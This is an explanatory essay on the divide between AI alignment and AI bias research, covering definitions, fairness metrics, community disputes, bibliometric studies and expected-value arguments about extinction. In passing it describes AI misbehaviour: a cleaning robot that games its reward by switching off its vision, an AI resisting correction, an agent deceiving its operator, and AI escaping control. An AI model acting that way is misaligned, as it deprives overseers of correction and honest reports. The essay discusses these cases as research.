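# Why Alignment Researchers Sometimes Dismiss Work on AI Bias, and Whether They Are Right

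## Two research fields and what each means by alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Bias researchers study AI systems that treat or describe people differently according to the group they belong to, such as a lending model that turns down black applicants more often than equally qualified white ones. Some alignment researchers think bias research is irrelevant to their work. They fear loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Compared with that, they see a biased lending model as a minor problem or a different subject altogether.

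Research on alignment and research on bias mostly come from separate communities. AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI systems, though the name has come to refer to the people most concerned with catastrophe. AI ethics is research on the moral and social effects of AI, and it centers on bias, discrimination, fairness and accountability. Both communities talk about alignment but often mean different things by it.

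### From superintelligence to a cleaning robot

Alignment research began with people who worried about machines far more capable than any that existed. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine clever enough to improve its own design would keep doing so and soon far surpass human intelligence. He called this an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, took the idea seriously, and his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* tried to describe the design features that would make such a machine benevolent. The Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues explained in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

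The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of danger an "existential risk," meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) opens with an example of racial bias, which is a little surprising given the later quarrel. A bank uses machine learning to recommend mortgage applications for approval, and a rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that its algorithm isn't given the applicant's race. Yet approvals for black applicants keep falling, and in a test with ten equally qualified applicants, the algorithm accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones. An auditor who could read the algorithm might find that it uses addresses in a way that penalizes people who once lived in poor areas. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that algorithms which take over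 social decisions must be open to inspection.

They then turn to general AI and superintelligence. The designer of a toaster expects people to put in bread, and if someone puts in a cloth, it may catch fire. A general AI system would act in thousands of situations its designers had not foreseen, so they could not specify the right behaviour for each one and would have to check what the system was trying to do. With superintelligence, the possible harm would grow from an unfairly refused mortgage to the end of humanity.

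The research agenda that brought these worries into mainstream machine learning left most of the superintelligence out. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents: harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. They thought that talk of extreme scenarios tended to become speculative and imprecise. Their running example is an office cleaning robot, and it can go wrong in five ways:

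- It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster (negative side effects).
- Its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision (reward hacking).
- It throws out things that belong to someone, because asking the owner every time costs too much (scalable oversight).
- It experiments with a wet mop and an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- It learns its trade in an office and then does damage on a factory floor (distributional shift).

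Near the end of their paper, Amodei and colleagues list neighbouring problems, including how to stop machine learning systems from discriminating. They credit this work with "both urgency and great promise" and expect it to overlap fruitfully with their own. So the founding technical agenda of AI safety left fairness research to others but did not dismiss it.

### From a workshop to two conferences

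Those others had been organising for about two years. In December 2014, a one-day workshop called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning met in Montreal as part of the field's main conference. NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, the organisers' announcement, drew on a White House review of "big data" which had warned that automated decisions could discriminate unintentionally. The organisers wanted to know which formal properties would make a classifier fair, and whether it could have them and stay accurate. The subject was new. A data scientist who attended and reported on the day in mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014) had left a job in 2011 to study these questions, and at that time knew of nobody else paying attention to them.

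By February 2018 the workshop had become a conference in New York. It expected more than 450 people and had 17 reviewed papers and a programme that combined computer science with law and social science, according to ACM FAccT, as the conference was renamed after its 2020 meeting. One of its two prizes went to a study of a risk-prediction tool that was already helping staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screen calls about child maltreatment. That kind of work became typical of the field. In the same year Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited commercial face classifiers, including IBM's, and identified racial bias. Bias researchers usually studied products that had already been used on people, while alignment researchers were reasoning about systems that did not exist yet.

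The two subjects still sometimes appeared at the same conference. Three weeks before the New York conference, the first Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) opened in New Orleans. Its *Program Guide* (2018) lists a session on value alignment, which included a paper on incorrigibility (an AI system's resistance to correction), followed directly by a session on bias and fairness with the same chair. The sponsors included the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute. But Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that most collaborations now stay within one community or the other. They attribute the split partly to how each field explains failures. Safety researchers tend to blame a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers point to institutions whose old inequalities the system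 has absorbed and scaled up.

### Trying to do what the operator wants

The phrase "AI alignment" came into use around 2016 among people thinking about very advanced systems. In 2018 Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the cleaning-robot agenda, gave it a narrow definition, under which an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." This is called intent alignment, and it concerns only motive. Suppose A buys apples because it believes H likes them, when H prefers oranges. A has made a mistake, but it is still aligned. An aligned system may also misread an instruction, miss a side effect or even commit a moral error, since the definition treats working out the right thing to do as a separate problem.

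Most people use the word more broadly. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) gives the common description, which is that AI systems should act in accordance with human intentions or values. The difference between intentions and values matters because, as Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out, a person's intentions may be clear but faulty, and a system that follows them faithfully can then do harm. It also matters whose intentions count. Alignment researchers have mostly pictured one operator and one machine, but a deployed system affects many people who disagree, so *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) treats the choice of principles as partly a political question. Bias belongs to this many-person version of the problem, because a person it harms, such as a rejected applicant, is not the system's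 operator.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals that "alignment" can refer to. A system may count as aligned if it reliably does the task its developers set, if its use does not create or worsen bad social trends (this ideal covers bias), or if it is not working towards outcomes that would end in a takeover. A system can meet one ideal but not another. One of their examples is a recommender that maximises clicks, as its developers wanted, but gets people addicted.

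Discrimination also shows the difference between the two senses. If a lender wants to keep out black borrowers and its AI system understands this and complies, the system is aligned with its operator in Christiano's sense but badly misaligned by the broader standard. If the lender wants fair decisions, and the system tries to provide them but relies on addresses without recognizing that they stand in for race, the system has made an error but is still aligned under Christiano's definition. Conversely, an AI agent might treat every group alike while deceiving its operator about what it is doing, and no bias audit would catch the deception.

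It is hard to say what a credit-scoring model is "trying" to do, because it is a formula that turns an application into a number. Christiano admitted that his definition was imprecise on this point. Much of the early bias literature studied models this simple, which may be one reason alignment researchers thought its results were about something else.

Christiano preferred the narrow definition partly because the problems it left out seemed to him much less urgent. When the computer engineer Wei Dai objected, Christiano agreed that a definition should not be used to rank research by importance and said he should not have put it that way. He kept the definition as a way to discuss one problem separately from the others.

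### How a model comes to discriminate

A model can be biased even if nobody intended it to be. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019), Suresh and Guttag follow a machine learning project from start to finish and identify the points where bias can enter. A hiring model illustrates most of them.

Suppose a company trains the model on ten years of its own records. If its managers favoured men, the model learns that preference from the records. This is called historical bias, and better sampling does not cure it because, as *ECHO* (2025) notes, even flawless data reflect the inequalities of the world they describe. If few older people ever applied, the model has little data on them and will probably judge them less reliably, which is called representation bias. If the test data have the same gap, nobody will notice the problem.

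The company must also decide what the model should predict. It wants good employees, but it can't measure that quality directly, so it uses something measurable, such as supervisors' ratings. If supervisors rate one group more harshly for the same work, the labels are wrong for that group before training starts. Suresh and Guttag call this measurement bias. Alignment researchers describe the general problem in terms of a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what people want.

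Bias can also come in after the model is finished. The company may have bought it to help recruiters, who then stop reading the applications it ranks low. The model now makes decisions that its builders meant a person to make.

### A hundred applicants from each group

Whether the finished model is fair depends on the fairness measure, a formula that compares the model's decisions or errors across groups. The same model can be fair by one reasonable measure and unfair by another.

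Suppose 100 people apply from group A and 100 from group B, and 50 are qualified in group A and 30 in group B. A model selects every qualified applicant and nobody else. It is fair by a measure called equal opportunity, which compares the share of qualified applicants selected from each group, because that share is 100% in both. It is unfair by demographic parity, which compares the share of all applicants selected, because it selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B.

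The company could override the model and take equal numbers from each group, qualified people first. The gap then turns up somewhere else.

| Who gets the job | Share of all applicants selected (A / B) | Share of the qualified selected (A / B) | Share of the unqualified selected (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the qualified | 50% / 30% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| 40 from each group | 40% / 40% | 80% / 100% | 0% / 14% |
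| 50 from each group | 50% / 50% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 29% |

More careful engineering will not remove the conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified people selected and *f* the share of unqualified people selected. The group's overall selection rate is then *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, their selection rates differ by (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>)(*t* − *f*), which here is 0.2 × (*t* − *f*). This difference is zero only when *t* equals *f*, meaning that being qualified makes no difference to an applicant's chances. No useful hiring model can therefore satisfy all three columns of the table, though a lottery would.

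The example also assumes that someone knows who is qualified. Suppose 45 people in group B were actually qualified, but harsh ratings had led to 15 of them being recorded as unqualified. The model would still select the 30 recorded as qualified, and it would still look perfect when checked against the records, even though it had rejected a third of the qualified people in group B and none in group A.

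Someone therefore has to choose the measure and decide how far to trust the labels before anyone can say whether the model meets its target. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) uses the removal of bias from language data as a small example of the same difficulty. One well-known method deleted the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". This seemingly sensible choice required a judgement about which associations are stereotypes, and the data could not supply that judgement. Großmann wants people to specify the target in advance, because otherwise they can label any bad outcome "misalignment" after the fact and the word explains nothing.

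### Less important, or no use at all

People who dismiss bias research may be making either of two claims. The priority claim is that bias research matters less than work on existential risk. The stronger irrelevance claim is that bias research contributes nothing to preventing catastrophic misalignment. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's contrast between a refused mortgage and the end of humanity is the main premise of the priority claim, but it doesn't support the irrelevance claim. Their bank example, in which they call for algorithms that people can inspect, counts against the irrelevance claim.

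Evidence against one claim may not count against the other. If an experiment on a biased model produced a reliable way to catch AI systems that conceal their reasons, the irrelevance claim would be false. A defender of the priority claim could welcome that result and still argue that the same researchers would have done more good by studying concealment directly. If extinction from AI turned out to be far less likely than alignment researchers fear, the priority claim would be much weaker, but bias research might still do nothing to prevent extinction.

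## What the dismissal looks like and how common it is

Few alignment researchers have written a paper arguing that bias research is worthless. The dismissal turns up in forum comments, social media posts and conversation, and many accounts of it come from people complaining about it. Examples are easy to find, but it is hard to say how many people share the view.

### Remarks on forums and on Twitter

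Alignment researchers often try out ideas on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. One user described a general distaste there for research on bias and discrimination. According to this user, members think such research misses the point because it doesn't address the kind of misalignment that could end humanity. The user disagreed, arguing that alignment researchers happily study programs that cheat at video games, and that a biased model has likewise learned behavior in training that nobody wanted.

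One person replied that the public already worries about bias roughly as much as it should, and that the topic can pull researchers into political fights they might reasonably prefer to avoid. Someone could believe both and still think bias research is excellent.

Another commenter, who came from AI ethics, was blunter, and thought that LessWrong, whose members are mostly white, had gone from sarcasm to keen interest once researchers found models biased against white people as well as against other groups. This is one person's impression of a whole site. Another possible explanation for the new interest, though not for the sarcasm, is more innocent: a bias produced by developers' attempts to remove bias looks more like an alignment problem than one copied from old text.

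Many alignment researchers come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can with its members' time and money. In one discussion on the movement's forum, participants disagreed about whether alignment researchers were hostile to AI ethics. One thought the hostility came mostly from well-known ethics researchers attacking AI safety, while safety researchers were neutral or positive about ethics. The same person added that AI ethics also had harsh critics among ordinary machine learning researchers, anonymous trolls and popular writers close to effective altruism, such as the blogger Scott Alexander. An ethics researcher attacked by all of them might reasonably blame the whole group. Another participant's impression from the community's posts was that it rated fairness research somewhere between useless and very slightly good. A third replied that plenty of people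 worried about advanced AI wanted a truce.

Alexander isn't simply a critic, either. In December 2022 he wrote that people who wanted less racist AI and people who wanted AI not to kill them needed to get on the same side, because the leading AI companies did not know how to control their systems.

The quarrel had reached a general audience a few months earlier. Piper (2022), in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, an article for the news site Vox, described AI ethics and AI alignment as separate camps even though they often worked on similar problems. Genetic Literacy Project's *What future dangers might artificial intelligence introduce* (2022) reprints part of the article, including her account of what each camp thought of the other. She wrote that ethics researchers saw alignment people as obsessing over future problems that might never arrive, while many alignment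 people saw the ethics work at top AI companies as public relations that did nothing to change where AI was heading. Piper noted that most AI ethics experts, when surveyed, did not expect those companies to start putting moral and social concerns first. The two camps therefore partly agreed on this point. The alignment people's complaint was about what companies did with ethics research, so it doesn't show that the research itself was poor.

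Piper also observed that alignment people often did not know what the ethics researchers were working on. She quoted a thread on AI policy by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Clark (2022) complained that it was hard to bring the AI community together because some people who worked on long-term policy "tend to ignore, minimize, or just not consider" the harms that AI was already doing. He found this very alienating.

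Clark worked at a company founded to make AI safe, so this was criticism from inside the community. It was also one of dozens of deliberately provocative posts, and "some people" could be any number. Elsewhere in the thread he sympathized with the other side, writing that raising the problems of alignment in public was like signing up to have rotten vegetables thrown at you or to be called a bigot. He also thought people talked so much about bias because it was at least somewhat tractable. Researchers can measure and audit for bias, while nobody had any idea what to do about many of the long-term problems.

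Later in 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just taken leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI, said in a talk that months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other", and he compared them to the rival Judean liberation fronts in a Monty Python film. The mathematician Olle Häggström retells the story at the start of *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He thought Aaronson had exaggerated, though less than one might wish.

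### Complaints in both directions

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some of the angriest criticism came from researchers who also wanted to restrain AI companies. They objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and neglected the harm the industry was already doing.

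*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) uses this episode to introduce a catalogue of what each side holds against the other. The authors gathered the complaints from newspapers, blogs and social media, and withheld some references to protect individuals. They say the complaints are about stereotypes that do not describe most people accurately. The catalogue is a good guide to which accusations are in circulation, but it does not measure how common each one is.

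The ethics researchers complain that alignment researchers disregard their expertise and play down the risks they study. They have heard people call their concerns a fight over status, or politically one-sided "pet issues". Some lost standing at work for raising problems, often at companies that now fund or at least praise alignment work. The ethics researchers also suspect that alignment researchers, many of them well-off white men with elite educations, worry about extinction because it is one of the few AI disasters that would affect them.

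Alignment researchers complain that ethics researchers have dismissed the danger of uncontrollable AI with insults rather than good arguments. Bristow and colleagues found writers calling the concern a fetish, a pseudo-religion and a form of advertising for AI companies. One dismissed language models as "spicy autocorrect". To people who expect AI to become uncontrollable, fixing only the harms that ethics researchers study looks like rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic. This comparison is about priority, since those harms may still need fixing, and it leaves open whether studying bias could help people keep AI under control.

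The most sweeping attack on AI safety came from Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the audit of face classifiers, and the philosopher Émile Torres. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, these movements share an interest in remaking humanity through technology or in securing a vast future for it, and many people in AI safety have ties to at least one of them. In their 2024 article *The TESCREAL bundle*, Gebru and Torres connected these ideas to eugenics.

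Häggström, who says his heart is on the safety side, describes the article as page after page of digging for old grievances. Among other things, he objects to how it quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton had said that the possibility of digital intelligence replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but that bias and discrimination were happening now and people needed to confront them urgently. According to Häggström, Gebru and Torres cut the second half. If he is right, they turned a statement of priorities into something closer to a dismissal.

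Torres has also argued that AI safety researchers can't be trusted as allies even when they call for a slowdown. They share intellectual roots with the accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, and Torres expects them to join the race once they believe they have solved alignment. Häggström found this absurd at first but came to see some basis for it, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed a statement about the risk of extinction and were still racing to build more capable systems.

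A worry can be correct even if it grew out of disreputable ideas, so none of this settles whether an AI system could escape human control. Bristow and colleagues make a related point using the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a general concept, such as justice, and people's particular conceptions of it. Critics can reject one conception of AI safety, such as one that treats superintelligence as humanity's destiny, and keep the general aim of preventing disasters. Bristow and colleagues also note that the critics of TESCREAL are themselves unsure how many AI researchers hold these views.

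Häggström found that calls for the other side to stop stealing attention came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, although he had expected them from both sides. His only examples from the safety side were comparisons like Hinton's and the occasional snide remark from Yudkowsky. The safety researchers he spoke to almost never complained about ethics researchers' work, but they were annoyed at being told to stop talking about their own.

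This is useful evidence that the two sides are not equally hostile, but his search could easily miss the kind of dismissal that Clark described. A safety researcher who thinks bias is a minor problem has no reason to demand that bias researchers be quiet and can simply leave their papers unread. An ethics researcher who thinks that talk of extinction helps AI companies avoid regulation has a reason to object in public. Counting public attacks will therefore detect more of the ethics researchers' hostility than of the safety researchers' indifference.

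### Four kinds of paper

For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers dated up to July 2025, split almost equally between AI ethics and AI safety. For ethics, they took everything from the AIES and FAccT conferences since 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they started with an existing collection of safety papers and added work, including preprints, from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

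They then had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and score it from 1 to 4 on engagement and on integration. An engagement score of 1 meant that the paper never mentioned the other field, and a 4 meant that the other field's positions were its main topic. An integration score of 1 meant that the paper worked entirely inside one field, and a 4 meant that it built a method or proposal that served both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated 1 and 2 as low and 3 and 4 as high, which gave four combinations. The disengagement shares below were calculated by subtracting the shares of the other three combinations from 100%.

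| Category | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Across both fields, 95.4% of papers were disengaged, but this figure doesn't measure how common dismissal is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, yet their scores don't measure intent. Someone who writes a paper on making image classifiers robust to noise, and has no reason to discuss hiring discrimination, gets the same low scores as someone who thinks hiring discrimination is a waste of time. Most research papers don't discuss most neighbouring fields. To know whether 95.4% is high, one would need the same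 figure for two fields whose researchers get on well, such as computer vision and speech recognition.

Many disengaged papers did mention the other field. About 40% of safety papers referred to AI ethics, while 25% of ethics papers referred to AI safety. The mentions were usually brief, such as a citation in the introduction, but this difference is not what one would expect if safety researchers had a strong general contempt for ethics.

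Confrontation was rare in both fields. The percentages work out to 26 confrontational ethics papers and 6 confrontational safety papers, so an ethics paper was more than four times as likely to be confrontational. The difference is statistically significant and agrees with what Häggström found by reading.

"Radical confrontation" is a strong name for some of these papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use it for direct efforts to discredit the other side, but their category includes any paper that discusses the other field at length without combining the two fields. One argument they give as an example is that fears about losing control of AI assume a level of functioning that deployed systems often lack. That is ordinary criticism, and perhaps good criticism of the systems its authors had in mind. The number of papers that set out to discredit a whole field may be even smaller than the number in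 this category.

To check the language model's scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had first placed outside the disengaged group, and 100 chosen at random from inside it. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is mediocre. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it, and changed their own scores when persuaded. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62.

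The later figures look better, but by then the raters had read the model's explanation, so they were no longer an independent check on the model. The explanation might have pointed them to a passage they had missed, or it might just have been convincing. The earlier figures are the safer guide to how well a fresh reader would agree with the model.

The model may also have missed some papers that do discuss the other field. More than 3,300 papers ended up in the disengaged group, and humans checked only 100 of those the model had put there. Even if all 100 had been correct, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. That would be about 100 misplaced papers, three times the number in the confrontation category. Errors on that scale wouldn't change the broad finding that most papers don't discuss the other field, but they might change the exact sizes of the small categories.

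The study's largest gap is in its collection, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say may not capture discussion on social media or on influential safety forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. FAccT publishes critical essays by social scientists, so an ethics researcher who thinks AI safety is misguided can make that argument in a conference paper. But a safety researcher with a low opinion of fairness research would probably express it in an online comment, which this method can't find. The study is good evidence that alignment researchers seldom attack bias research in their papers, but it doesn't show how often they disparage it elsewhere.

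### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied researchers rather than their arguments. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model discard the irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers. They labelled a paper pure safety if it had only safety terms, pure ethics if it had only ethics terms, and mixed otherwise. They labelled each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers together.

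They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. If two groups of about equal size chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about half, so the separation looks large.

But some of it comes from how researchers are labelled. Suppose Ana has written only about reward hacking and Ben only about fairness. If they write a paper together, its terms count towards both their labels, and at least one label becomes mixed. Two pure specialists from opposite sides can therefore never appear as co-authors. Since Roytburg and Miller report links between the groups, their analysis must have sorted at least some mixed authors into one camp or the other. So they overstate the result when they describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

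The same feature exaggerates the separation. A shared paper pushes its co-authors' labels in the same direction, so those labels would tend to match even if researchers had no preference for similar collaborators. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had assigned the labels at random. This test is sensible for some purposes, but it can't remove the problem, because shuffling breaks the connection between an author's label and the papers it came from.

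Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51.0% had used terms from both fields. A single term from the other field was enough to count, and not all of these people are experts in both. But only 9.5% of papers used terms from both, so a fair number of researchers apparently do some safety work and some ethics work in separate papers. That would be unlikely if the two communities despised each other, at least among people who publish at these conferences.

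Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields is fragile because it depends on very few people. They found the shortest chain of co-authors linking each pair of authors on opposite sides, and the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of these chains. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the same 1% still lay on 52.9%, so the division between the fields accounts for about five percentage points. Most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few senior people have written papers with almost everybody and would therefore link any two groups of authors.

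Roytburg and Miller also report a more modest result that is easier to trust. Within five steps along these chains, 16.9% of safety and ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels. So people in different fields are somewhat further apart than people in general. The labelling problem affects this figure too, and they left out preprints, where much safety research appears.

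Neither pair of researchers asked anyone what they thought of the other field. Their work suggests that the two fields mostly work separately, with a moderate number of people in both. It doesn't show what share of alignment researchers think bias research is pointless. An anonymous survey could, if it asked about the priority claim and the irrelevance claim separately.

### Why the two groups stayed apart

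Part of the distance between the two groups comes from their training in different subjects, rather than from arguments or dislike. Bristow and colleagues trace AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies shape their technologies. Alignment has older roots in control theory problems from the mid-twentieth century. To describe the field's present membership, Bristow and colleagues cite *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues in First Monday in 2024. They take from it the idea that AI safety today is largely an epistemic community, a network of people who share a view of which problem matters and how to study it, brought together in this case by the wish to prevent an existential catastrophe.

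A community of this kind can form strong opinions about a neighbouring field without meeting anyone who works in it. Bristow and colleagues say that the two groups often have not interacted in any depth, so they talk past one another. This fits Piper's observation that alignment people often didn't know what ethics researchers were doing.

Ethics researchers usually submit their papers to peer-reviewed conferences, while safety researchers often release theirs as preprints or blog posts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also cite Ahmed and colleagues on this safety research habit. Publishing this way is faster, which suits a field that expects AI to change quickly. But a blog post without peer review can look amateurish to outsiders, and people used to blog posts can see conference papers as slow and cut off from the debate.

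Ethics and safety researchers also disagree about evidence. Ethics researchers can point to applicants a hiring model has rejected. Safety researchers have to rely more on theoretical arguments, probability estimates and tests that provoke a model into misbehaving. Bristow and colleagues report that critics accuse safety researchers of putting numbers on catastrophes without evidence. Safety researchers could reply that waiting to observe a catastrophe is too dangerous.

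Roytburg and Miller describe what they call the scoping argument, that a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" may give an engineer no idea what to change in a model's design or training. This is a real difficulty with some work in AI ethics, but it is an odd reason to dismiss research on bias in particular, because Clark attributed all the attention bias receives to the fact that people can measure it.

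Funding probably matters, but the evidence for it is thin. Roytburg and Miller list separate funding streams among the things that keep the fields apart. Bristow and colleagues report that ethics researchers described their rivals as better organised and with richer backers, though some alignment researchers dispute this. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think money, lobbying and differences between the communities may be the main causes of open confrontation, but they did not study any of these. Researchers on both sides whose salaries depend on one view of AI risk have an obvious motive to find the other view unimpressive, so this motive can't explain why one side would be more dismissive.

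Häggström offers two psychological explanations for his opponents' views, which he labels as speculation. Ethics researchers often open a talk by joking that it won't be about the Terminator, and he suspects that after enough repetitions the speaker starts to believe that the whole subject of AI catastrophe is silly. He also thinks that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may struggle to make sense of a disaster that kills everyone. Both suggestions deserve caution because they explain why his opponents are wrong. An ethics researcher could just as easily say that people who have never been refused a loan because of their race struggle to see such a refusal as a disaster.

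His third suggestion is for his own side, the safety researchers. Many of them defended their work by appealing to longtermism, the view that our actions matter most for their effect on the very long-term future and the enormous number of people who may live in it. He now thinks this was a mistake in public debate because it made the danger sound remote. Safety researchers who believe AI could kill people alive today can say so.

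Some of the disagreement would remain even if both groups attended the same conferences and had the same funders. Bristow and colleagues think it stems partly from different estimates of how likely AI is to escape human control. Alignment researchers generally expect that if the technology keeps developing, people will eventually be able to build agents they can't control at all. Ethics researchers tend to think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. Their values also differ. Safety research mostly reflects a utilitarian concern for the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics research gives special weight to those who are already worst off. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely and counts present and future lives equally will find it hard to see a biased lending model as urgent, even if they know the research on bias well and admire the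 people who do it.

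## The argument that extinction outweighs discrimination

Most people who rank bias below loss of control explicitly or implicitly multiply the number of lives extinction would end by how much a project would lower the probability of extinction. The number of lives is so large that the product looks impressive even when the reduction in probability is tiny.

The best-known version of this argument is in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He argues that on many theories of value, even fairly small cuts in existential risk have enormous expected value (the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability). His cautious estimate, which leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers, puts the loss from an existential catastrophe at more than 10<sup>16</sup> human lives. On that estimate, lowering the risk by one millionth of one percentage point would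 be worth at least 100 million lives.

Almost all of those lives belong to people who don't exist yet. As The New York Review of Books recounts, the philosopher Derek Parfit defended counting them by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He guessed that most people would see the biggest moral difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because killing the last 1% would also destroy humanity's whole future. Toby Ord studied under Parfit and later wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't*, Ord explains that he wants to protect a "wonderful and vast future."

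The philosopher Hilary Greaves puts the conclusion more carefully, in a way that leaves room for other top priorities. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, she writes that lowering the probability of existential catastrophe even slightly could plausibly score very highly, and that if so, these risks should plausibly be one of our top priorities.

### Counting only people alive today

Someone who doubts we owe anything to people who may never exist can leave them out of the calculation and count only the about 8 billion people alive now. Suppose a research project lowers the probability of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.999%. The project would then save 80,000 lives in expectation (8 billion × 0.00001).

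For comparison, suppose another team corrects a hospital model that underestimates how ill black patients are, and the correction saves 500 lives. That would be an outstanding result for a bias project. Whether the extinction project does more good depends entirely on how much it reduces the risk of extinction.

| Cut in the probability of extinction (percentage points) | Expected present lives saved |
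|---|---|
| 1 | 80 million |
| 0.001 | 80,000 |
| 0.000001 | 80 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.8 |

If the extinction project cuts the probability of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, it outweighs the hospital team's work by 160 to 1. The hospital team's work outweighs it by about 6 to 1 if the cut is only 0.000001 points, and the two are equal at roughly 0.000006 points. Nobody can measure a change in the probability of extinction that small, or even one a thousand times larger.

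A defender might arrive at 0.001 by assuming that 1,000 alignment researchers will together cut the risk from 10% to 9%, an average of 0.001 percentage points each. But the total reduction could be three points or zero, or even negative if alignment research makes AI systems easier to sell and so speeds up the race to build stronger ones. One more researcher could also contribute more or less than the average, depending on how many are already working on the problem.

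The hospital team's side of the comparison is also uncertain, though less so. Doctors can count deaths before and after the correction. But most discrimination deprives people of loans, jobs or liberty, and someone has to decide how many refused loans are as bad as a death.

### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Surveys can't show how much a given project would reduce the risk of extinction, because pollsters ask only how large the risk is. The answers still matter, since no project can remove more risk than there is.

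Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median answers for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

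| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Killing a tenth of humanity is far short of extinction, so these experts would presumably give lower figures for extinction. But the question also leaves out a future in which AI systems take permanent control while killing few people, which would be an existential catastrophe too. Most people alive today will have died of something else by 2100, so anyone who counts only present people should look mainly at the earlier columns.

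Other estimates are higher or lower, and they often measure different things. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative put the chance of "catastrophic harm" within five years at 10% if nobody adds safeguards. But their definition includes any event that costs more than $100 billion, even if nobody dies. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Both figures include events far less severe than extinction, so they shouldn't be used in a calculation about it.

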